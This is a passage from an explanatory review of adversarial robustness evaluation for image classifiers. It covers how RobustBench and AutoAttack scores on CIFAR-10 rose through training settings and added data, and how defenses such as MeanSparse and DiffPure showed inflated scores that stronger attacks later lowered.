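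Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model ranked 29th on this measure, above more than a dozen newer defenses. Most of those defenses had some real robustness, typically between 30% and 43%. The best models were still variants of adversarial training.

The common test also stopped designers from gaining 30 points by choosing a weak attack, but they could still raise a model's rank by making AutoAttack in particular fail.

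### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues objected that the standard setting was "unrealistically strong". They argued that a change of 8/255 fools the classifier but leaves traces that even a simple detector can find, so such an attack would rarely succeed in practice.

The detector by Lorenz and colleagues uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Adversarial changes look like scattered noise in the picture, but they show up clearly in the strengths of these waves. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the wave strengths of natural and attacked images. A second version applied the same method to the network's inner layers.

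They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy and reported how often each attack fooled the network and how often it also got past the detector. These results are for the detector that sees only the image and uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Also passed the detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
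| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack (ℓ2) | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The detector's pass rate on their images was near 50%, which means it could hardly tell them from natural ones.

The detector caught FGSM and PGD as easily as AutoAttack, so the problem is not specific to AutoAttack. These attacks all use the full limit, even when a smaller change would work. APGD is designed only to raise the loss, not to keep the change small. AutoAttack also includes FAB, which does minimize the change, but FAB runs only on images that the first two attacks fail on, and an undefended network would have left almost none.

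The network that Lorenz and colleagues tested also had no defense, so a change of 8/255 was far more than necessary to fool it. Carlini and Wagner had needed only about 0.013, or 3/255, to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench uses the 8/255 limit for networks trained to withstand it, which Lorenz and colleagues did not test. The best of those networks still classify most of the attacked images correctly.

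They expected the objection that 8/255 was too large, so they repeated the AutoAttack tests with smaller limits. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 2/255 fooled the network on 94.41% of images, and 9.75% also passed the detector. At 1/255, the figures were 56.39% and 14.85%. They concluded that other attacks beat AutoAttack even at its best setting, but their own results contradict this for one of the two detectors. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, AutoAttack at 1/255 got past the image detector 54.64% of the time, compared with 48.33% for DeepFool and 46.00% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. AutoAttack did remain well behind against the detector that reads the network's inner layers.

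They also claimed that results from CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images. On ImageNet at the 8/255 limit, AutoAttack got past the image detector 11% of the time at 32 by 32 pixels, 4.33% at 64 by 64 and 0.67% at 128 by 128. But RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, where the rate at the largest size was 17%. These tests also measure how easy an attack is to detect at different image sizes, not whether a model that ranks high on CIFAR-10 would rank high on larger images.

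The most serious weakness in the argument is that none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on images from each attack and tested it on more images from the same attack. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017, by attacking ten detectors, that such a test proves little, and Croce and Hein cite that study as one reason why the field needed a better test. An attacker who knew about the Fourier detector could replace its random forest with a smooth substitute and add the substitute's output to the loss, or could make smaller changes to the images.

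Nobody in this exchange has shown that such an attack would work, but after the earlier failures, it is up to the detector's designers to try one. They would also need to report false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score, a combined measure of errors, of 96.31% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. If the test had equal numbers of natural and attacked images, the detector also rejected about 8% of the natural ones.

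The objection is partly right, since a real attacker need not keep to the 8/255 limit and might prefer a change that is harder to detect. But the score is only about whether a misclassified image exists within the limit, so it doesn't matter whether a detector would notice the particular image the attack found.

### One size or the whole curve

The choice of 8/255 has another consequence. A model's robust accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, and RobustBench reports one point on that curve. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, called such a fixed limit arbitrary and proposed measuring how large a change it takes to halve the model's clean accuracy. They found that accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the change grew:

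η(D) = η(0) · e^(−λD), so that the half-distortion is D½ = ln 2 / λ

Here η(0) is the clean accuracy and D is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had a half-distortion of 0.10 under a white-box attack. An adversarially trained version had 2.56, about 25 times as much, but its clean accuracy was 60.8% instead of 77.9%. A robust-accuracy score mixes clean accuracy and half-distortion, and reporting them separately avoids this. But the half-distortion is a single number, so it describes the whole curve only if the curve has this shape.

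Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose measuring the whole curve. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change to each image, as FAB does. Once these distances are known, the robust accuracy at any limit is the share of images whose distance is larger. Take two imaginary models and five images, with distances in steps of 1/255:

| | Smallest change found for images 1 to 5 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Average distance |
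|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 80% | 0% | 8.8 |
| Model B | 3, 6, 14, 18, 25 | 60% | 40% | 13.2 |

Model A scores best at the usual perturbation limit but has no robustness at twice that limit. A designer who trains only for the usual limit has no reason to avoid this.

To rank models without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues take the area under each curve, which equals the average distance. They build an ideal model by taking the largest distance that any model achieved for each image. In the example, these distances are 3, 9, 14, 18 and 25, which average 13.8. Each model's Defense Optimality Index is its area divided by the ideal model's area, so model A gets 0.64 and model B gets 0.96.

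Scionis and colleagues replace AutoAttack with combinations of minimum-norm attacks. A program selected these combinations on 17 models, adding whichever attack brought the largest improvement per query. The user can choose a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. AutoAttack's query count depends on the model, since it stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it. On the 13 models kept for testing, the count ranged from 192 to 6,691 under the ℓ∞ limit.

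Under the ℓ∞ limits that RobustBench uses, AutoAttack was still slightly better than the largest combination, which matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models and was 0.2 points worse on average. Under the ℓ2 limit, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by an average of 1.5 points. But many of those models were trained against ℓ∞ changes. On the four CIFAR-10 models in the full set that were trained against ℓ2 changes alone, the two methods' scores were within 0.1 points of each other. This is good evidence that AutoAttack does nearly as well as current gradient attacks can on standard adversarially trained models, which make up most of the board.

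The ranking depends more on the chosen limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. Some movement is inevitable, because at a limit of zero the models rank by clean accuracy. For ℓ∞, they observed only one reversal beyond the standard limit, between two ImageNet models.

The type of limit also made a large difference. By the new index, a model by Gowal and colleagues ranked first of 20 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but 16th under ℓ2 and 14th under ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes. They had trained it only against ℓ∞ changes.

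The index gives equal weight to every size of change until the ideal model fails, which avoids choosing one limit. Model B scores higher in the example mainly because of two images that withstand large changes, but a user who cares only about changes up to 8/255 would still prefer model A. The index also depends on which models are compared, since adding one can raise the ideal curve and lower the other models' scores.

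A more serious limitation for a public ranking is that all the attacks in the new combinations follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks therefore can't fairly evaluate defenses with obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to test such defenses. Without a similar attack, a defense's curve could look excellent at every perturbation size because its gradients are obfuscated, as defensive distillation's results once did at a single size.

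## How the CIFAR-10 score rose from 44% to 74%

The best 2024 model scored 73.71%, about 30 points above Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%. Roughly 8 of those points came from running their training method with better settings, and about 13 came from training on more images, first real and later synthetic. Larger networks and new loss functions account for most of the rest.

### A public contest for attackers

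Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think their networks would withstand new attacks. For several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points inside the bound and found that it reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and invited other researchers to try.

In 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues let attackers change each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fool a network that reads handwritten digits (*mnist challenge*). They set the same task for a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255 (*cifar10 challenge*).

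For the first few months, the organizers kept the networks' weights secret, so entrants had to attack a substitute and hope the attack would transfer. They published the training code, the network design and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, which would have exposed any later change. In October and December 2017, they released the weights and opened new rankings for white-box attacks. Each entrant sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images. The organizers checked that the changes were within the limit and measured the network's accuracy on them.

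| Lowest accuracy under | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without the weights, 2017 | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| The organizers' own white-box attacks, late 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| White-box attacks by other researchers | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |

Almost four years of new attacks lowered the digit score by only 1.6 points. The CIFAR-10 score fell by 3 points, to the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured with AutoAttack. Both results fit the conjecture fairly well.

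The contest design also helped. It ranked attacks on a fixed network, so nobody could tune the network to the attacks, and competition could only lower the score toward its true value.

But a weak defense would still have failed under this design. A contest to attack thermometer encoding, for example, would have ended with a score near zero. The format also covers only one network at a time, so it can't show which of several training methods is best. The organizers hoped that later work on defenses would adopt the format, but RobustBench instead fixed the attack and let the models vary.

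### Six new records

Carmon and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 record to 59.53% in 2019. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models at DeepMind and combined the changes that helped. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), Wang and colleagues (2023), Peng and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) each raised the score further. The table gives each model's best known robust accuracy in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench and leaves out some smaller steps, such as a score of 60.04% in 2020.

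| Model | Year | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
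| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More than half of the rise came before the end of 2019. Clean accuracy rose with every record, so the models did not become more robust by losing accuracy on ordinary images, but this increase explains little of the gain in robustness. Of the images a network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 51% correctly under attack in 2017, compared with 79% in 2024. If that share had stayed at 51%, the higher clean accuracy would have added only about 3 points to the score.

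The April 2026 copy lists no model published in 2025 or 2026. This may be due more to the upkeep of the ranking than to the research, because Croce and colleagues' code repository had gone about 11 months without an update by early 2026. A vision transformer, a different type of network, reportedly reached 74.97% in a 2025 AAAI conference paper, but RobustBench does not list it.

### TRADES, and what the board credits to it

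Many papers after 2017 proposed a new loss function for adversarial training. The best known is TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Ordinary adversarial training computes the loss only on the attacked image. TRADES uses both versions of the image:

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f(x) )

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives for image x, and CE is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are equal. The number β sets how much stability under attack counts relative to accuracy on the original image.

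Suppose a network assigns a picture of a dog a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat", and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The cross-entropy on the original picture is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. With β = 6, the total loss is about 1.97, and nearly all of it comes from the change in the network's answer. Ordinary adversarial training would give a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, computed from the attacked picture alone.

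TRADES uses a WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. It scores 53.08% on RobustBench, 9 points more than Mądry and colleagues' model, which the board lists under the same architecture. Most of that difference turned out to have causes other than the new loss function in TRADES.

### Stopping earlier

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy throughout. They trained the network for 200 passes through the images and cut the learning rate after passes 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images, measured under a 10-step PGD attack, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on the attacked training images.

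Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, neural networks usually keep getting better on test images, or at least don't get much worse, so researchers tended to train for as long as possible. In adversarial training, doing so made networks less robust on test images in all four image collections that Rice and colleagues tried.

TRADES had avoided the problem because its code stopped training soon after the first cut in the update size. When Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then applied early stopping to ordinary adversarial training by keeping the network from its best point in training. With the network design and 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, this network reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent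 improvements to the training algorithm.

Using the test images to choose when to stop training would itself inflate the score. Rice and colleagues checked for this on a smaller network by choosing the stopping point with 1,000 images held out from the training set. Robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images, so choosing with the test images explains almost none of the gain.

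### Weight decay

Early stopping did not explain why Rice and colleagues' networks were more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even without it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind 21 published methods and found that they varied widely. The number of passes through the training images ranged from 30 to 300. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a setting that pulls all of a network's weights slightly toward zero at each update. Researchers had paid little attention to weight decay.

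Pang and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 and changed only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 (Mądry and colleagues, TRADES) | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 (Rice and colleagues) | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 6 points while clean accuracy hardly changed, so a designer looking only at clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one weight decay value over another. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first but also began to overfit sooner.

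The score in the last row of the table is 8 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' score, with the same basic method and listed architecture and no additional images. At their weight decay, the score was already 4.7 points higher. Early stopping probably explains most of those 4.7 points, though other training details also differed.

TRADES has a much smaller lead over ordinary adversarial training when both methods use the same settings. All the scores below come from AutoAttack or a similar combination of strong attacks.

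| Comparison | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed on RobustBench | 44.04% | 53.08% | 9.0 |
| Pang and colleagues, same settings | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, same settings | 50.80% | 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, with additional real images | 58.41% | 59.45% | 1.0 |

Rice and colleagues had found no advantage for TRADES, and Gowal and colleagues note the disagreement. But the later tests used stronger attacks and agree with each other, so TRADES probably does help, by one or two points rather than nine. Raising the weight decay to 0.0005 added another 2 to 4 points to the TRADES scores, which was enough for Pang and colleagues to beat every earlier model trained without additional images.

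### Later changes to the training method

Later methods scored higher on the same architecture, still without additional images. Adversarial weight perturbation, by Wu and colleagues, briefly shifts both the image and the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update, so that training favors weights that still work after a small change. It scored 56.17% in 2020. The best WideResNet-34-10 on RobustBench trained without extra images comes from a 2022 paper and scores 58.04%. That is nearly 6 points above well-tuned ordinary adversarial training, so early stopping and weight decay do not explain all the progress.

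The exact order of these methods is uncertain. Seven WideResNet-34-10 models score between 56.17% and 58.04%, most of them within half a point of the next. When Gowal and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network ten times with identical settings, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Many gaps on the leaderboard are not much larger than that, and some may also reflect differences in weight decay and other settings.

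Testing with PGD made some changes look better than they were. MART, a training method that gives more weight to misclassified images, produced moderate gradient masking in Gowal and colleagues' tests. One large MART network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Pang and colleagues tried a method that stops the attack early during training. It raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points and lowered PGD accuracy by less than 1 point, but it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 2 points. A researcher relying on PGD alone might have adopted both methods.

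### Half a million real images

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting, including stronger weight decay and two ways of altering the training images. None of these did significantly better than early stopping. Only adding more training images did, and half a million of them raised robust accuracy under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8% on their smaller network.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and collecting more labelled ones takes work. Carmon and colleagues got around this in 2019 with pseudo-labels:

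1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 pictures selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

The labelling classifier is easy to fool, but it labels only unaltered pictures, which it does well. The attack comes later, when the new network trains.

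Gowal and colleagues tested the additional images on a WideResNet-28-10, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% with ordinary adversarial training and from 51.91% to 59.45% with TRADES, about 7.5 points each time. Clean accuracy rose by about 6 points. On their largest network, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 65.87%. Under controlled conditions, no change of loss function had a comparable effect.

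### Millions of synthetic images

From 2021, researchers also trained classifiers on images from generative models, mainly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Because the generative models had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, RobustBench does not count their output as extra data, and it lists its leading model as trained without extra data.

The next table shows results from Gowal and colleagues (2020 and 2021), Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023). Each column covers one type of network. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, a WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million, and a ResNet-18 is much smaller than both.

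| Additional images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.14% |
| Real (2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Real (2021) | – | – | 66.56% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic (2023) | – | 67.31% | – |
| 50 million synthetic (2023) | – | – | 70.69% |

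In 2021, the largest network still scored slightly higher when trained with half a million real images than with 100 million synthetic ones. By 2023, synthetic images had overtaken real ones by 4 points. Wang and colleagues achieved this with fewer than 100 million synthetic images, so the number of images does not explain the gain. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, they credit the improved generative models. The training methods in these papers also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

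With 100 million synthetic images, even the ResNet-18 beat every model on the leaderboard that had trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The best of those models, a WideResNet-34-20 from 2024, scores 58.09%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang et al., 2023) reports 61.10% without additional images, but RobustBench lists only a version of that network trained with additional real images. Models trained with 50 million and 300 million synthetic images reached 70.69% and 73.71%, about 10 to 16 points above these two results.

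Robust overfitting may explain why a generative model can help even though it learned only from the same 50,000 images. A network can memorize how to resist attacks on those particular images, and adding many new ones makes this harder. Additional real images would help for the same reason, as would any new information they contain.

### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues had expected larger networks to raise their score. In their experiments, a small network could learn to classify unaltered digits, but when trained on PGD attacks it gave every image the same label. They argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes because it has to give the right answer for the whole region around each image.

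In the three rows of the table where the additional images were the same, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, added 2.7 to 3.5 points. Size seems to help less without additional images. One method trained without them scored 56.26% on a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% on a WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues gained another 2.1 points by going from a WideResNet-82-8 to a WideResNet-94-16, both trained with 300 million synthetic images. They also worked out how the score depends on network size, data and computation, which a later section covers.

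Gowal and colleagues got further gains from small changes. Without additional images, averaging a network's weights during training, instead of using just the final weights, helped about as much as switching to TRADES. A smoother rule for passing signals between layers also helped.

### Adding up the gains

The table splits the 29.7-point rise into steps along one path through these results. Each row starts from the score where the previous one ended.

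| Change | Score after the change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' original model | 44.04% | – |
| Early stopping, more weight decay and other settings | 52.19% | 8.2 |
| Larger network, TRADES, weight averaging and smaller changes | 57.14% | 5.0 |
| Additional real images | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Better data augmentation (altering images during training) | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 50 million synthetic images instead of real ones | 70.69% | 4.1 |
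| 300 million synthetic images, a still larger network and other changes | 73.71% | 3.0 |

The share of credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are added. The larger network would get more if it came after the additional images, because it makes better use of them. Some rows also compare different papers, so they include differences that nobody isolated. Still, only a large error would change the main result, which is that new loss functions contributed much less than better settings and more images. Papers on new loss functions were also the most likely to mistake a better setting for a better method.

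All of these gains came from some form of adversarial training. The April 2026 leaderboard also includes models that add a component to an already trained network. One of them, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the official record, but a different attack lowered that score, as a later section describes.

CIFAR-100 scores followed a similar pattern. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 28.42% in 2019 to 36.88% in 2020, with additional real images, and to 42.66% in 2023, with 50 million synthetic ones. The 2020 method scored only 30.03% without additional images. ImageNet scores are harder to compare because the limit is smaller (4/255) and the networks differ, but early stopping mattered even more there. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published ImageNet network, its robust accuracy under PGD fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

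## High scores that later attacks lowered

AutoAttack, the common test, largely kept useless defenses from reaching the top of the ranking. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, AutoAttack's result is within 0.4 points of the best known robust accuracy for 94 of the 98 defended models. The other four are k-winners-take-all, two versions of MeanSparse, and a network that contains a differential equation. Later attacks lowered their scores by 2 to 11 points.

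A small difference can also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack on the model. Many designers whose defenses fell outside the admission rules still tested them with AutoAttack, and its results for those defenses could be wrong by 25 points or more.

### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues introduced MeanSparse in 2024. It modifies a network that has already had adversarial training, without training it again. Each of the network's internal outputs has an average value μ over many images. MeanSparse replaces an output v with this average if the two are close:

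m(v) = μ if |v − μ| ≤ τ, and otherwise m(v) = v

Here τ is a threshold. The designers reasoned that small variations around the average matter little for recognizing a picture but that an attacker can exploit them.

Suppose an output has an average of 2.0, the threshold is 0.5 and a picture gives 2.3. MeanSparse passes on 2.0. If the attacker raises the output to 2.4, MeanSparse still passes on 2.0, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show that raising the output further would help. At 2.6 the output is more than 0.5 from the average, so MeanSparse passes on 2.6 instead of 2.0. BPDA with the identity function as the substitute uses a derivative of 1, so the attack keeps raising the output and can find this jump.

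Outputs outside the threshold still have ordinary derivatives, so the network's gradient is incomplete but not zero. MeanSparse therefore met the ranking's requirement that models generally have nonzero gradients.

| Base model | Base model alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
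| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1 and 2 points, but the modified network scored below its base model under the BPDA attack. All these scores are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network weaker, but they leave no evidence that it makes one stronger. RobustBench shows no reliability warning for the two CIFAR-10 entries, so Square Attack evidently found few adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

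The designers' code page, SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse*, lists eight modified networks and calls the results record-breaking. All eight scored higher under AutoAttack, by 0.7 to 4 points. Three of those gains disappeared under BPDA, a result the page does not mention. The other five, including three on ImageNet, need the same test before anyone relies on them.

Nothing on the code page suggests that Amini and colleagues knew their operator was misleading the attack. They had a plausible reason for the change and kept it after the score under AutoAttack rose. Selecting for higher scores can go wrong in this way without any intent to cheat.

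MixedNUTS introduces another method that builds on trained networks and tests it against a stronger adaptive version of AutoAttack. This attack lowered the method's CIFAR-10 score only from 70.08% to 69.71%, and RobustBench lists the lower figure as the best known one.

### A network that solves a differential equation

Kang and colleagues (2021) had earlier added a different component, a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), to a trained network. An ordinary layer computes its output in one step, while a neural ODE changes the network's internal values continuously for a set time, following a learned rule. Kang and colleagues trained the rule to have stable resting points, so that values shifted slightly by an attack should drift back toward a point that the network classifies correctly.

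On RobustBench, this component seemed to raise the robust accuracy of a network by Rebuffi and colleagues from 66.56% to 71.28%. Images made with APGD to fool the network without the component lowered the score to 64.20%. The attack on a substitute had done better than a white-box attack, which was one of the five warning signs from 2018. RobustBench marks the 71.28% AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable.

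Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested the same method on another base network and traced the error to the gradient. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a gradient, stores every step of the forward pass. The adjoint method uses less memory because it solves a second differential equation backward from the final result and reconstructs the intermediate values along the way. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but computers solve differential equations in steps, and the errors from those steps can build up.

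If a rule shrinks a value at a rate equal to its size, and the computer takes steps of half a time unit, each forward step subtracts half of the current value, so 1 becomes 0.5 and then 0.25. Going backward, each step adds half of the current value, so 0.25 becomes 0.375 and then 0.5625 instead of returning to 1. An adjoint gradient computed along this path is for a different starting point. Rules with stable resting points are particularly prone to this error because values that converge going forward spread apart going backward.

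| Lee and Kim's test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Base network without the neural ODE | 53.69% |
| With the neural ODE, adjoint gradients | 57.76% |
| With the neural ODE, ordinary backpropagation | 49.28% |

The neural ODE seemed to add 4 points to the base network's score, but an attack with better gradients put the combined network 4 points below the base. Kang and colleagues had used the adjoint method in their own tests, so a numerical mistake is enough to explain the high score. There is no sign that they designed the component to defeat AutoAttack.

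### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, revived an old idea with a much better generative model. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to clean images before classifying them, and both had failed in 2018. The new defense, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model's ability to remove noise from pictures:

1. Add random noise to the possibly altered image.
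2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step is

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where x is the image received, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the amount of noise t grows. On a common schedule of 1,000 steps, √α is about 0.95 after 100 steps and √(1 − α) is about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, where the 8/255 limit is about 0.06. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the largest change an attacker may make.

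Nie and colleagues proved that natural and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases. More noise also destroys more of the picture, so the defense must add enough to hide the attack while leaving the object recognizable. The proof does not show that this amount makes the two kinds of image similar enough, and an attacker who knows the defense can look for changes that survive it.

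DiffPure has an advantage over adversarial training because its designers don't have to choose an attack to train against. The same diffusion model can protect any existing classifier.

Nie and colleagues also recognized that they needed an adaptive attack. Earlier purification papers had often avoided computing the full gradient because memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid this problem, and noted that its gradient is accurate only if the numerical error is small. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure beat the adversarially trained models in their comparison by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 score as 70.64%.

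### Better gradients for DiffPure

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shorter version of the defense. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they cut the number of steps until the whole gradient calculation fit in memory. Their graphics card could handle at most 20 denoising steps. They then used the resulting images to attack the full defense.

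The main attack used 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. The test used 512 CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit.

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from the shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients from the shortened process | 46.84% |

The better gradients alone lowered the score under PGD by more than 27 points. Even with these gradients, AutoAttack left the score about 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. One likely reason is that AutoAttack's APGD shrinks its steps when the loss stops rising. Against a randomized defense, the loss may fall only because the latest run drew different noise, so APGD can shrink its steps too early.

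BPDA was the weakest attack in the table, although it had broken several purification defenses in 2018 and many designers had considered it the strongest practical attack on such defenses. It treats purification as if it left the image unchanged, so it ignores how the attacker's changes affect the diffusion model's output. Lee and Kim lowered the accuracy of DISCO, which uses a neural network to predict clean pixel colors, from 47.18% under BPDA to 0%. They lowered the accuracy of ADP, an earlier relative of DiffPure, from 66.91% to 33.48%.

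The shortened process gives only an approximate gradient, so the DiffPure result might still have been far too high. *ADBM* (2024) reports a separate test that used the gradient of the full process. To save memory, the test stored only some of the intermediate results and recomputed the others. DiffPure with 100 denoising steps kept 45.83% accuracy under PGD with EOT, about one point below Lee and Kim's result. The similar results suggest that the approximate gradient was already good enough, although both figures are upper bounds and the two tests may have used different settings.

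*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. All three problems were already known in 2018, and similar ones had led to RobustBench's admission rules. DiffPure's designers had therefore used AutoAttack on a kind of defense that RobustBench's organizers considered too hard for a standard test. They had also tried to write a proper adaptive attack and described its main weakness, so the high score looks like an honest measurement error, not the result of tuning against AutoAttack.

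### How a weak attack chose the wrong setting

GDMP, another diffusion defense, purifies the input image repeatedly and guides the process so that the result stays similar to the input. This guidance preserves details of the picture, but it can also preserve any changes an attacker made. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two measures of similarity.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
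|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared difference between pixels | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

A designer who relied on BPDA would see almost no difference in robustness between the three settings and would reasonably pick the last, which has the best clean accuracy. Under the stronger attack, that choice loses more than 31 points of robust accuracy. This could happen without anyone looking for a way to fool BPDA, because its results don't distinguish a robust setting from a weak one.

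The weak gradients also led to the wrong advice about combining defenses. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together, but in Lee and Kim's tests, purification made adversarially trained networks less accurate under attack. Under PGD, a network by Gowal and colleagues had 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% with a moderate amount of purification noise and 52.97% with twice as many noise steps. A TRADES network's accuracy fell less, from 55.32% to 51.52%. Adversarial training teaches a network to handle attacked images, but purification gives it a different kind of image.

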